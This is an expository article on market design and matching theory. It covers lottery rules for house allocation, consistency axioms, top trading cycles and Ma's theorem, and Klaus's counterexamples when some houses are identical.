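Several reasonable rules satisfy fractional consistency, including the *serial rule*, which Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin introduced in 2001. Everyone starts "eating" their favourite object at the same speed. When an object runs out, those who were eating it move on to the best one left. The fraction of each object that a person has eaten after one unit of time is their chance of getting it.

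In the example where persons 1 and 2 rank the objects a, b, c and person 3 ranks them b, c, a, persons 1 and 2 finish a at time 1/2. All three then eat b until time 2/3 and c until time 1, which gives the same chances as random serial dictatorship. If person 1 leaves with their fractions of the objects, persons 2 and 3 still finish a at time 1/2 and b at time 2/3. In general, whoever leaves takes exactly what they would have eaten, so every object runs out when it did before and the others' chances stay the same.

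Heo shows that the serial rule is the only rule that satisfies consistency and three other conditions. First, no other lottery can be at least as good for everyone and different for someone. Second, everyone must find their lottery at least as good as an equal chance of getting each object. Third, if someone changes their ranking only below a certain object, their chances of getting that object and those above it must not change.

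The serial rule is efficient in a stronger sense than random serial dictatorship. Suppose two people rank four objects a, b, c, d, and two others rank them b, a, d, c. Under random serial dictatorship, each person has a 5/12 chance of their favourite, 1/12 of their second choice, 5/12 of their third and 1/12 of their last. The serial rule gives each person a 1/2 chance of their favourite and a 1/2 chance of their third choice, which all four prefer.

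The probabilistic serial rule is not strategy-proof, though. Suppose person 1 ranks the objects a, b, c, person 2 ranks them b, a, c, and person 3 ranks them b, c, a. If everyone reports honestly, person 1 gets a with probability 3/4 and c with probability 1/4. If person 1 instead reports b, a, c, the probabilities become 1/2 for a, 1/3 for b and 1/6 for c. Person 1 therefore does better by lying if they mainly want to avoid c.

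Demeulemeester and Pereyra's *Rawlsian rule* also satisfies fractional consistency. It minimizes the largest chance that any person has of getting their least preferred object, then the next largest, and so on. It then does the same for the chances of getting one of their two least preferred objects, then one of their three least preferred, until only one assignment of chances is left. In the opening example, it gives persons 1 and 2 equal chances of a and b, and gives c to person 3, the only one who doesn't rank it last.

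If person 1 leaves with half of a and half of b, the other halves and all of c remain. The rule again gives the halves to person 2 and c to person 3. In general, if those who stay could divide the remaining fractions in a way that is better by the rule's criterion, the whole group could have done better too, with the person who left keeping the same fractions. That is impossible, because the rule had already chosen the best assignment for the whole group.

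The Rawlsian rule was designed for housing cooperatives in Uruguay, whose members want to avoid giving some families their favourite apartment and others one near the bottom of their list. Demeulemeester and Pereyra tried it on the rankings from 24 cooperatives. The serial rule gave at least one family some chance of its least preferred apartment in 22 of them, compared with only three under the Rawlsian rule. In one cooperative with 39 families, no family could get anything worse than its 14th choice under the Rawlsian rule, while about eight families could be expected to under the serial rule. But fewer families got their first choice under the Rawlsian rule.

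The Rawlsian rule can also reward lying. In the opening example, person 3 prefers b to c but gets c for certain. If they claim to rank the objects b, a, c, everyone appears to like c least, so each person gets it with probability 1/3. Person 3 gets b the rest of the time, so they do better than if they had told the truth.

### From three people to four

Han (2016), in *On the consistency of random serial dictatorship*, proves that random serial dictatorship has a fractionally consistent extension if and only if there are fewer than four people.

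When there are three people, we can define the extension without conflict. Suppose two different problems leave the same capacities for persons 1 and 2 after a third person has left. The third person must then have had the same lottery in both. Random serial dictatorship is non-bossy, so persons 1 and 2 also had the same chances in both problems, and the extension can give them those chances.

With four people, two can leave, and the capacities that remain show only what these two took together. Consider two problems that differ only in the rankings of persons 2 and 4:

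| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | a, b, c, d | a, b, c, d |
| Person 2 | a, c, b, d | a, d, b, c |
| Person 3 | b, a, d, c | b, a, d, c |
| Person 4 | b, d, a, c | b, c, a, d |

Going through all 24 orders gives these chances for persons 1 and 3, in twenty-fourths:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 in problem A | 11 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Person 3 in problem A | 2 | 11 | 1 | 10 |
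| Person 1 in problem B | 11 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Person 3 in problem B | 2 | 11 | 3 | 8 |

In both problems, persons 1 and 3 together have 13/24 of a, 13/24 of b, 11/24 of c and 11/24 of d, so the reduced problems are identical when the other two leave with their fractions. A consistent extension would have to give person 1 a 10/24 chance of c because of problem A and an 8/24 chance because of problem B, so no consistent extension exists.

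Han also shows that no rule, including random serial dictatorship, can combine fractional consistency with strategy-proofness, ex-post efficiency and symmetry between people. The table shows which properties each of the rules above lacks.

| Rule | Equal treatment of equals | Ex-post efficient | Strategy-proof | Fractionally consistent | Draw-first consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship with a fixed order | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
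| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for fewer than four people | No |
| Serial rule | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Rawlsian rule | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Equal-chance rule | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### How far three axioms determine the lottery

Consistency is not available, but Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved in 2001 that the other three properties in the table are enough to single out random serial dictatorship for three people and three objects. Whether this holds for larger problems stayed open for more than two decades, until Christian Basteck and Lars Ehlers found other rules with the same properties for every problem with at least five people and five objects.

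*The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness* (Ben Zaquen and Holzman, 2026) settles all the remaining cases, assuming that there are at least two people and two objects and that everyone prefers any object to nothing.

| Number of people | Numbers of objects for which the axioms leave only random serial dictatorship |
|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | All |
| 4 | Only 4 |
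| 5 or more | None |

None of the three axioms links problems of different sizes, so the uniqueness result for three people does not restrict what a rule does with four.

The uniqueness proofs change one person's ranking at a time by swapping two neighbouring objects. Under a strategy-proof rule, such a swap can't change that person's chances of getting any other object or of getting nothing, so once those chances are known for one set of rankings, they are also known for the next.

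With three people and two objects, a and b, the method takes only a few lines. If all three prefer a, equal treatment gives each of them a 1/3 chance of a, of b and of nothing. If person 3 switches to preferring b, their chance of nothing stays at 1/3. They never get a, because someone who prefers a would then have b, and the two would want to swap. So person 3 gets b with a chance of 2/3. By equal treatment, persons 1 and 2 each have a 1/2 chance of a and half of the remaining 1/3 chance of b, or 1/6. Random serial dictatorship gives the same chances.

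With four people and two objects, we have some freedom in choosing the rule when two people prefer a and the other two prefer b. Random serial dictatorship then gives each person a 5/12 chance of their favourite and a 1/12 chance of the other object. We could instead draw one person at random from each pair and give each of them their favourite, so that everyone has a 1/2 chance of their favourite and otherwise gets nothing. This alternative rule still uses random serial dictatorship in all other cases.

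This new rule treats equals equally and is ex-post efficient and strategy-proof. If preferences are evenly split and someone who prefers a claims to prefer b, three people appear to prefer b, and the liar's chances are 1/6 for a and 1/3 for b. That is worse than the 1/2 chance of a they would get by telling the truth. Someone who lies to create an even split gives up any chance of their true favourite and is no more likely to get an object. For an even split, the axioms allow any chance of the favourite from 1/4 to 1/2, as long as everyone's total chance of getting an object stays at 1/2.

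Population monotonicity still allows more than one rule, even among rules that agree on all smaller problems. The new rule agrees with random serial dictatorship for up to three people and differs from it only when four people are evenly split over which of two objects they prefer. If one of the four leaves with nothing, each of the others has at least as good a lottery as before, and if a fifth person arrives, nobody gains. Resource monotonicity excludes the new rule, because adding a third object that all four like least lowers each person's chance of getting their favourite from 1/2 to 5/12.

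Ben Zaquen and Holzman explain the general pattern similarly. For many sets of rankings, random serial dictatorship satisfies the swap constraints with slack, so one can adjust the chances slightly without violating any. The hardest case with a unique answer was that of four people and four objects. Researchers had previously settled it only with the help of computers, and Ben Zaquen and Holzman prove it by case analysis.

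They also test whether further axioms would restore uniqueness. Adding anonymity and neutrality does not, because Basteck and Ehlers's alternative rules already satisfy both. Basteck and Ehlers had asked about *bounded invariance*, under which a person who changes only the lower part of their ranking doesn't affect anyone's chances of the objects above it, but adding it does not restore uniqueness either. Nor does adding non-bossiness and one more monotonicity condition, if the problem is large enough. It remains open whether any natural axiom about people's individual chances would single out random serial dictatorship in large problems.

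*An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule* (Basteck, 2025) replaces strategy-proofness with *probabilistic monotonicity*. This axiom requires that the probability of a complete assignment not fall when preferences change so that everyone ranks what they get in it at least as high as before. Only random serial dictatorship satisfies this axiom together with ex-post efficiency and equal treatment of equals.

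The stronger axiom excludes the new rule for four people. When all four prefer a, there is a 1/12 chance that person 1 gets a, person 2 gets b and the others get nothing. If persons 3 and 4 switch to preferring b, getting nothing is still their last choice, so the axiom requires that this probability not fall. It stays at 1/12 under random serial dictatorship but drops to zero under the new rule, because persons 1 and 2 then never both get an object.

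## Housing markets: where consistency does not fix the rule

In a *housing market*, unlike the problems so far, each person starts out owning a house. People can swap houses but not pay one another. Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf introduced this model in 1974, along with a procedure they credited to David Gale.

Under *top trading cycles*, each person points to the owner of the house they like best, who may be themselves. As in Takamiya's proof for house allocation, the pointers always form at least one ring. Everyone in a ring takes the house of the person they point to and leaves. The others then point to the owner of their favorite remaining house, and this continues until nobody remains.

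In the following example, each house has the same number as its owner. Each person's ranking stops at their own house, because the procedure never gives anyone a house they like less.

| | Ranking | Gets |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2, 1 | House 2 |
| Person 2 | 3, 1, 2 | House 3 |
| Person 3 | 1, 3 | House 1 |
| Person 4 | 1, 5, 4 | House 5 |
| Person 5 | 3, 4, 5 | House 4 |

In the first round, person 1 points to 2, person 2 points to 3 and person 3 points to 1, so these three trade. Persons 4 and 5 each point to one of these three, but nobody points to 4 or 5. In the second round, 4 and 5 point to each other and swap.

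The result is in the core, because no group could do better by trading only its own houses. Persons 1, 2 and 3 have their favourites, and persons 4 and 5 could do better only if one of those three gave up their favourite house. Alvin Roth and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1977 that this is the only allocation in the core if nobody is indifferent between two houses, as Ekici and Yenmez (2026) recount in *Minimally rational reallocation of objects*.

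### Ma's theorem

A rule is *individually rational* if nobody gets a house they like less than their own. In 1994, Jinpeng Ma proved that top trading cycles is the only individually rational, efficient and strategy-proof rule when people's preferences have no ties. The theorem is about a fixed group, so it needs no linking axiom.

Goel and Tamura (2025), in *TTC Domains*, give a short proof, which we can follow in the example. Take any rule with the three properties, and suppose at first that persons 1, 2 and 3 each rank their favourite house first and their own second. Each must then get one of these two houses. If one of them keeps their own house, the person who wanted it must also keep theirs, and so on round the ring. So either all three trade or none do, and efficiency requires them to trade.

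If person 1 now reports their true ranking, they must still get house 2, because otherwise they would gain by going back to the other report. Person 2 therefore can't keep house 2, so they get house 3, and person 3 gets house 1. The same argument applies when persons 2 and 3 return to their true rankings. The ring makes this trade regardless of what persons 4 and 5 report, so we can set it aside and repeat the argument for those two.

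In 2024, Özgün Ekici showed that a condition on pairs can replace efficiency in this theorem. An allocation is *pair efficient* if no two people would both gain by swapping what they get. Checking pairs can miss a trade that needs three people, as we saw earlier. Here, if persons 1, 2 and 3 each keep their own house and rank it second to their favourite, no two of them would both gain by swapping.

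But suppose person 1 reports the ranking 2, 3, 1. If nobody trades, persons 1 and 3 would now both gain by swapping. If only those two swap, person 1 has house 3, and persons 1 and 2 would both gain by swapping. The whole ring must therefore trade, which gives person 1 house 2. By strategy-proofness, person 1 must also get house 2 under the first report, so the ring trades there too.

Ekici and Yenmez prove a similar theorem about the core. If a rule is strategy-proof and no individual or pair could ever do better with the houses they own, the rule must be top trading cycles. It follows that no larger group could do better either.

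### Who can leave a housing market

In the example, if person 1 leaves with house 2, person 2 has no house to trade and house 1 has no owner, so what remains is not a housing market. Ehlers (2012), in *Top Trading with Fixed Tie-Breaking in Markets with Indivisible Goods*, therefore applies consistency only when a group leaves with exactly the houses it brought. Such a group always consists of one or more whole rings. Here, persons 1, 2 and 3 can leave together, and so can persons 4 and 5, but no other group can leave while somebody stays.

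As Ehlers notes, consistency in a housing market is much weaker than consistency without ownership, where any group can leave with whatever it was assigned. It requires nothing if everybody trades in a single ring. Consistency is more demanding in a mixed model, where only some people own houses and priorities govern the rest. Schlegel, Klaus and Karakaya (2019), in *Top Trading Cycles, Consistency, and Acyclic Priorities for House Allocation*, show that a top trading cycles rule is then consistent only if the priorities satisfy an acyclicity condition.

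Even the weak version is useful, though. Ehlers shows that Ma's theorem still holds if we replace efficiency with consistency and weak Pareto optimality. Suppose that persons 1, 2 and 3 could all get their favourite houses by trading with each other, and each ranks their own house second, but a rule leaves them with their own houses. The others then have, among themselves, only the houses they brought, so they can leave. By consistency, the three who stay must still keep their own houses. This violates weak Pareto optimality, because all three would gain by trading.

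If consistency is not required, a rule could forbid all trade whenever somebody likes their own house best, and otherwise use top trading cycles. This rule would satisfy weak Pareto optimality, because no trade can make everyone strictly better off when someone already owns their favourite house.

Other linking axioms concern people who stay away on purpose. In kidney exchange, for example, a hospital might withhold a patient and donor from the common pool and later arrange a private swap with a participant. A rule is *withdrawal-proof* if no such plan can make either side of the swap better off without making the other worse off. *Endowment manipulations involving population variations in object exchange problems* (Fujinaka and Wakayama, 2025) proves that no individually rational rule is withdrawal-proof.

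The proof extends the two-person case to three people. With two people, a withdrawal-proof and individually rational rule must let them swap whenever both would gain. With three, suppose person 1 ranks the houses 3, 1, 2, person 2 ranks them 1, 3, 2, and person 3 ranks them 1, 2, 3.

- If person 2 gets house 1, person 3 should have stayed away. Person 1 would then have kept house 1, since they prefer it to house 2, and could have swapped it for house 3 afterwards. Both would have had their favourites.
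- If person 2 doesn't get house 1, person 1 should have stayed away. Persons 2 and 3 would then have swapped, and person 1 could have obtained house 3 from person 2 in return for house 1. Again, both would have had their favourites.

If we exclude only plans that make both people strictly better off, top trading cycles passes the test. Fujinaka and Wakayama show that it is the only individually rational and strategy-proof rule that does.

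### Ties and tie-breaking orders

Top trading cycles requires each person to have a single favourite among the remaining houses. If people can be indifferent between houses, the simplest remedy is *fixed tie-breaking*. We assign each person an order of the houses that does not depend on anyone's reported preferences, and use it to break that person's ties before running the procedure.

This can be inefficient. Suppose person 1 likes houses 2 and 3 equally and better than their own, person 2 ranks the houses 1, 3, 2, and person 3 ranks them 1, 2, 3. If person 1's order puts house 2 first, persons 1 and 2 swap and person 3 keeps house 3. Giving house 3 to person 1 and house 2 to person 3 instead would be better for person 3 and just as good for the others.

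Ehlers therefore requires only weak Pareto optimality. His theorem, published in final form in 2014, covers rules that are individually rational, strategy-proof, non-bossy, consistent and weakly Pareto optimal. For any such rule, there are tie-breaking orders under which top trading cycles always gives everyone a house they like exactly as much as the one the rule gives them. This assumes that nobody is indifferent between their own house and another. Otherwise, each person may need a second order for ties that involve their own house.

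We can find the orders from three-person problems. Suppose person 1 likes houses 2 and 3 equally and better than their own, and persons 2 and 3 both like house 1 best and their own house second. Person 1 must swap with one of them, and the house person 1 gets comes before the other in person 1's order.

Consistency makes these comparisons transitive. Suppose that, in three-person problems, person 1 swaps with person 2 rather than 3, and with 3 rather than 4. Now suppose all four are present, and persons 2, 3 and 4 all want house 1. Person 1 cannot swap with 4, because if person 2 then left with house 2, consistency would require the same swap among those who remain, but there person 1 swaps with 3. Person 1 cannot swap with 3 either, because if person 4 left with house 4, person 1 would have to swap with 2. So person 1 swaps with 2. They must still swap when person 3 leaves with house 3,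 so person 1 also swaps with 2 rather than 4 in the three-person problem.

Ehlers's result thus shows that three-person problems determine how well off everyone is in all larger ones. Without consistency, a rule could use one set of orders when the number of people is even and another when it is odd.

### Identical houses

Sandholtz and Tai (2025), in *Shapley-Scarf Markets with Objective Indifferences*, study housing markets in which houses come in types. Everyone is indifferent between houses of the same type, and nobody is indifferent between houses of different types. For example, two dormitory rooms with the same floor plan in the same building are much the same to any student. At the University of California, Berkeley, students rank combinations of housing complex and floor plan instead of single rooms.

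Sandholtz and Tai show that top trading cycles with fixed tie-breaking is efficient in these markets. The inefficiency in the previous example arose because person 1 was indifferent between houses 2 and 3 but the other two people were not. That cannot happen if the two houses are identical, because then everyone is indifferent between them. The rule is also *group strategy-proof*, meaning that no group can misreport together so that one member gains and none loses.

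The rule works well here, but Klaus (2026) proved in *On the difficulty of characterizing top trading cycles with identical houses* that neither Ma's theorem nor Ehlers's holds.

Klaus's main counterexample has five people. Persons 1, 2 and 3 own houses of type a, and persons 4 and 5 own houses of type b. People report only which type they prefer, so there are 32 possible sets of reports. Her rule matches top trading cycles with the tie-breaking orders below, for every group and every set of reports, except when all five are present and everyone prefers the type they don't own. Each person also ranks their own house first among houses of its type.

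| | Own type | Order for houses of the other type | Top trading cycles gives | Klaus's rule gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | a | 4, 5 | House 4 | House 1 |
| Person 2 | a | 4, 5 | House 5 | House 4 |
| Person 3 | a | 5, 4 | House 3 | House 5 |
| Person 4 | b | 1, 3, 2 | House 1 | House 3 |
| Person 5 | b | 1, 2, 3 | House 2 | House 2 |

Three people want the two houses of type b, so one of them cannot get one. Under top trading cycles, persons 1 and 4 point to each other and swap. Persons 2 and 5 then do the same, and person 3 keeps house 3. Under Klaus's rule, person 1 misses out and keeps house 1. The other four trade in a single ring, in which person 2 takes house 4, person 4 takes house 3, person 3 takes house 5 and person 5 takes house 2.

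Top trading cycles produces this allocation when person 1 prefers type a and everyone else wants to change type. Person 1 keeps house 1 in the first round, and the ring of four forms in the second. So when the other four all want to change type, person 1's report does not affect the allocation under Klaus's rule.

### Why the five axioms still hold

Klaus's rule is individually rational, efficient, group strategy-proof, non-bossy and consistent. Top trading cycles also has all five properties, so we only need to check the one case where the two rules differ.

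The allocation is individually rational because person 1 keeps their own house and everyone else gets the type they want. It is efficient because person 1 could get a type b house only by taking it from person 2 or 3, who also want that type.

Only person 1 could gain from a misreport here, since everyone else already has the type they want. Person 1's report makes no difference. If any of the other four claimed to prefer their own type, they would get a house of that type and be worse off, so no group containing such a person can manipulate the rule. A group also cannot gain by misreporting to bring this case about, because anyone other than person 1 who really preferred their own type would lose it by claiming otherwise.

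Non-bossiness holds for similar reasons. If person 1 changes their report, nobody's house changes. If anyone else changes their report, their own house changes too, so the axiom places no restriction on what happens to the others.

Consistency applies only when a group leaves with exactly the houses its members brought. Only person 1 alone or the other four together can do this. Part of the ring cannot, because if persons 2 and 4 left with houses 4 and 3, for example, person 3 would have no house to trade. If person 1 leaves, the rule uses top trading cycles for the other four, and they form the same ring as before. If the four leave, person 1 keeps house 1.

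The exceptional case also can't arise when people leave a larger group, because there are only five potential participants.

### Why no tie-breaking orders reproduce the rule

No other tie-breaking orders would produce the same types of house for everyone. Klaus shows this by looking at two cases in which her rule agrees with top trading cycles.

First, suppose person 5 prefers type b and everyone else wants to change type. Person 5 gets a house of type b, so only one is left for persons 1, 2 and 3. Whatever the tie-breaking orders, it goes to the one whose house comes first in person 4's order, because person 4 keeps pointing to that house, and so house 4 stays available to its owner, until the owner leaves. Klaus's rule gives person 1 the house of type b, so house 1 must come first in person 4's order. If instead person 4 prefers type b and everyone else wants to change type, the same argument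 shows that house 1 must also come first in person 5's order.

Now suppose all five want to change type. Persons 4 and 5 both point to person 1, who points to one of them, so person 1 immediately gets a house of type b. But under Klaus's rule person 1 keeps house 1. Person 1 therefore gets the type they want if just one owner of a type b house wants to trade but not if both do, a pattern that no fixed orders can produce.

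### Reports that nobody can make

Ma's proof fails here because it relies on preferences in which each person's first choice is the house they are due to get and their second choice is their own. Person 4 can't rank house 1 first and house 4 second, because houses 2 and 3 are identical to house 1 and so also rank above house 4. Person 4 can then get house 3 instead without violating individual rationality, and efficiency doesn't require a swap with person 1.

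Ehlers's proof also relies on such reports. His theorem holds for any set of possible preferences that includes all those without ties, but when some houses are identical, everyone's preferences must have ties.

Goel and Tamura show that, in markets without ties, Ma's theorem holds for a restricted set of preferences if and only if that set meets the *top-two condition*. This condition requires that, within every set of houses, any two houses that can each be ranked first can also be ranked first and second, in either order.

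Single-peaked preferences over three houses along a street, for example, violate this condition. Someone whose favourite is the east house cannot rank the west house second, because the middle house is closer to their favourite.

| Owner of | Ranking | Top trading cycles gives | Another rule gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| West house | East, middle, west | East | Middle |
| Middle house | East, middle, west | Middle | East |
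| East house | West, middle, east | West | West |

The other rule differs from top trading cycles only for these rankings, and it is also individually rational, efficient and strategy-proof. The owner of the west house would prefer the east house but cannot get it by misreporting their ranking. If they report the middle house first, they get it, and if they report their own first, they keep it. If all rankings were possible, they could report the east house first and their own second. By Ma's theorem, any rule with all three properties would then have to give them the east house.

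Goel and Tamura construct a similar rule whenever the condition fails. As in Klaus's example, one person gets their second choice so that a longer ring can form.

### Four people and two incompatible orders

Klaus's second example needs only four people. Persons 1 and 2 own houses of type a, and persons 3 and 4 own houses of type b. In the tie-breaking orders, each person again puts their own house first among houses of its type. Persons 1 and 2 put house 3 before house 4, and persons 3 and 4 put house 1 before house 2. The rule is again top trading cycles, except when all four people are present, person 4 prefers their own type and the other three prefer the type they don't own.

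| | Own type | Preferred type | Top trading cycles gives | Klaus's rule gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | a | b | House 3 | House 2 |
| Person 2 | a | b | House 2 | House 4 |
| Person 3 | b | a | House 1 | House 1 |
| Person 4 | b | b | House 4 | House 3 |

The exception gives the available house of type b to person 2 instead of person 1. In problems with all four people, top trading cycles would do the same if person 3 put house 2 before house 1. With that change, it gives everyone the same type of house as Klaus's rule for all 16 sets of reports.

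But when only persons 1, 2 and 3 are present and all want to change type, Klaus's rule has person 3 swap with person 1. Top trading cycles reproduces this swap only if person 3's tie-breaking order puts house 1 before house 2. So for each group separately, the rule looks like top trading cycles with fixed tie-breaking, but no single set of tie-breaking orders works for all groups.

Consistency doesn't reveal the conflict, even though it compares groups of different sizes, because all four people trade in one ring and nobody can leave without the others. Each person would get the same type of house as in the ring, and be just as well off, if persons 2 and 3 swapped and persons 1 and 4 kept their own houses. Person 4 could then leave with house 4, and consistency would require persons 2 and 3 to swap in the three-person problem too, which they don't.

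In Ehlers's model, non-bossiness prevents this trick. Someone indifferent between two houses can report a slight preference for the one they are getting. They still get the same house, but the report can break up the ring and change what others get, which non-bossiness forbids. When houses are identical, nobody can report such a preference.

### A computer search for smaller counterexamples

Ma's theorem concerns a fixed group, so the four-person rule is not a counterexample to it. To test whether the theorem fails for fewer than five people, Klaus ran a computer search over markets with two types of house. For each set of reports, the program listed the individually rational and efficient ways to assign the types. It then found every rule that picks one of these assignments for each set of reports and lets no group gain by misreporting.

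The table counts two rules as one if they always give everyone the same type.

| Houses of each type | Sets of reports | Individually rational, efficient and group strategy-proof rules | Of these, top trading cycles with fixed tie-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 and 1 | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 and 2 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 and 1 | 32 | 24 | 24 |
| 3 and 2 | 32 | 864 | 336 |

Klaus wrote this program with help from the AI model Claude. A second program, written with ChatGPT, used a different search method and confirmed that there is no counterexample in the first four rows.

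When some houses are identical, Ma's theorem still holds in markets with up to four people. It first fails with five people, and only if there are at least two houses of each type. In that case, most of the rules that satisfy the axioms are not top trading cycles with any fixed tie-breaking.

Ehlers's theorem requires at least four people. With three people and two types, individual rationality and efficiency determine the outcome unless all three want to change. In that case, the only owner of one type can swap with either of the other two, and each choice corresponds to a tie-breaking order.

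### Letting people leave with an equivalent house

Since houses of the same type are identical, it seems unnecessary to require a group to leave with exactly the houses it brought. In 2026, Mehmet Karakaya and Klaus proposed *type-based consistency*, which lets a group leave if enough houses of each type remain to give everyone who stays one like their own. The rule must then give everyone who stays the same type of house as before.

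This axiom excludes both counterexamples. In the four-person example, person 4 can now leave with house 3, which is identical to house 4. Person 2 had a house of type b when all four were present, but once person 4 leaves, the rule gives that house to person 1. In the five-person example, persons 2 and 4 can leave together because they take one house of each type, the same as they brought. Persons 1, 3 and 5 remain, and person 5 now swaps with person 1, although person 3 had a house of type b before they left.

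But type-based consistency also excludes many ordinary top trading cycles rules. Klaus considers markets with two types of house and rules in which each person puts their own house first among houses of its type. Klaus reports that such a rule satisfies type-based consistency only if owners of the same type of house use the same tie-breaking order for the other type, though they may disagree about which of the top two houses comes first. With two houses of each type, this condition excludes no such rules. In the five-person market, however, it requires persons 4 and 5 to put the same house last, and in Klaus's example they don't.

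No rule can combine type-based consistency with individual rationality, strategy-proofness and weak Pareto optimality when there are three types of house and at least two of those types each have two or more owners. The same is true if pair efficiency replaces weak Pareto optimality. It is still an open question which axioms would single out top trading cycles with fixed tie-breaking when some houses are identical.
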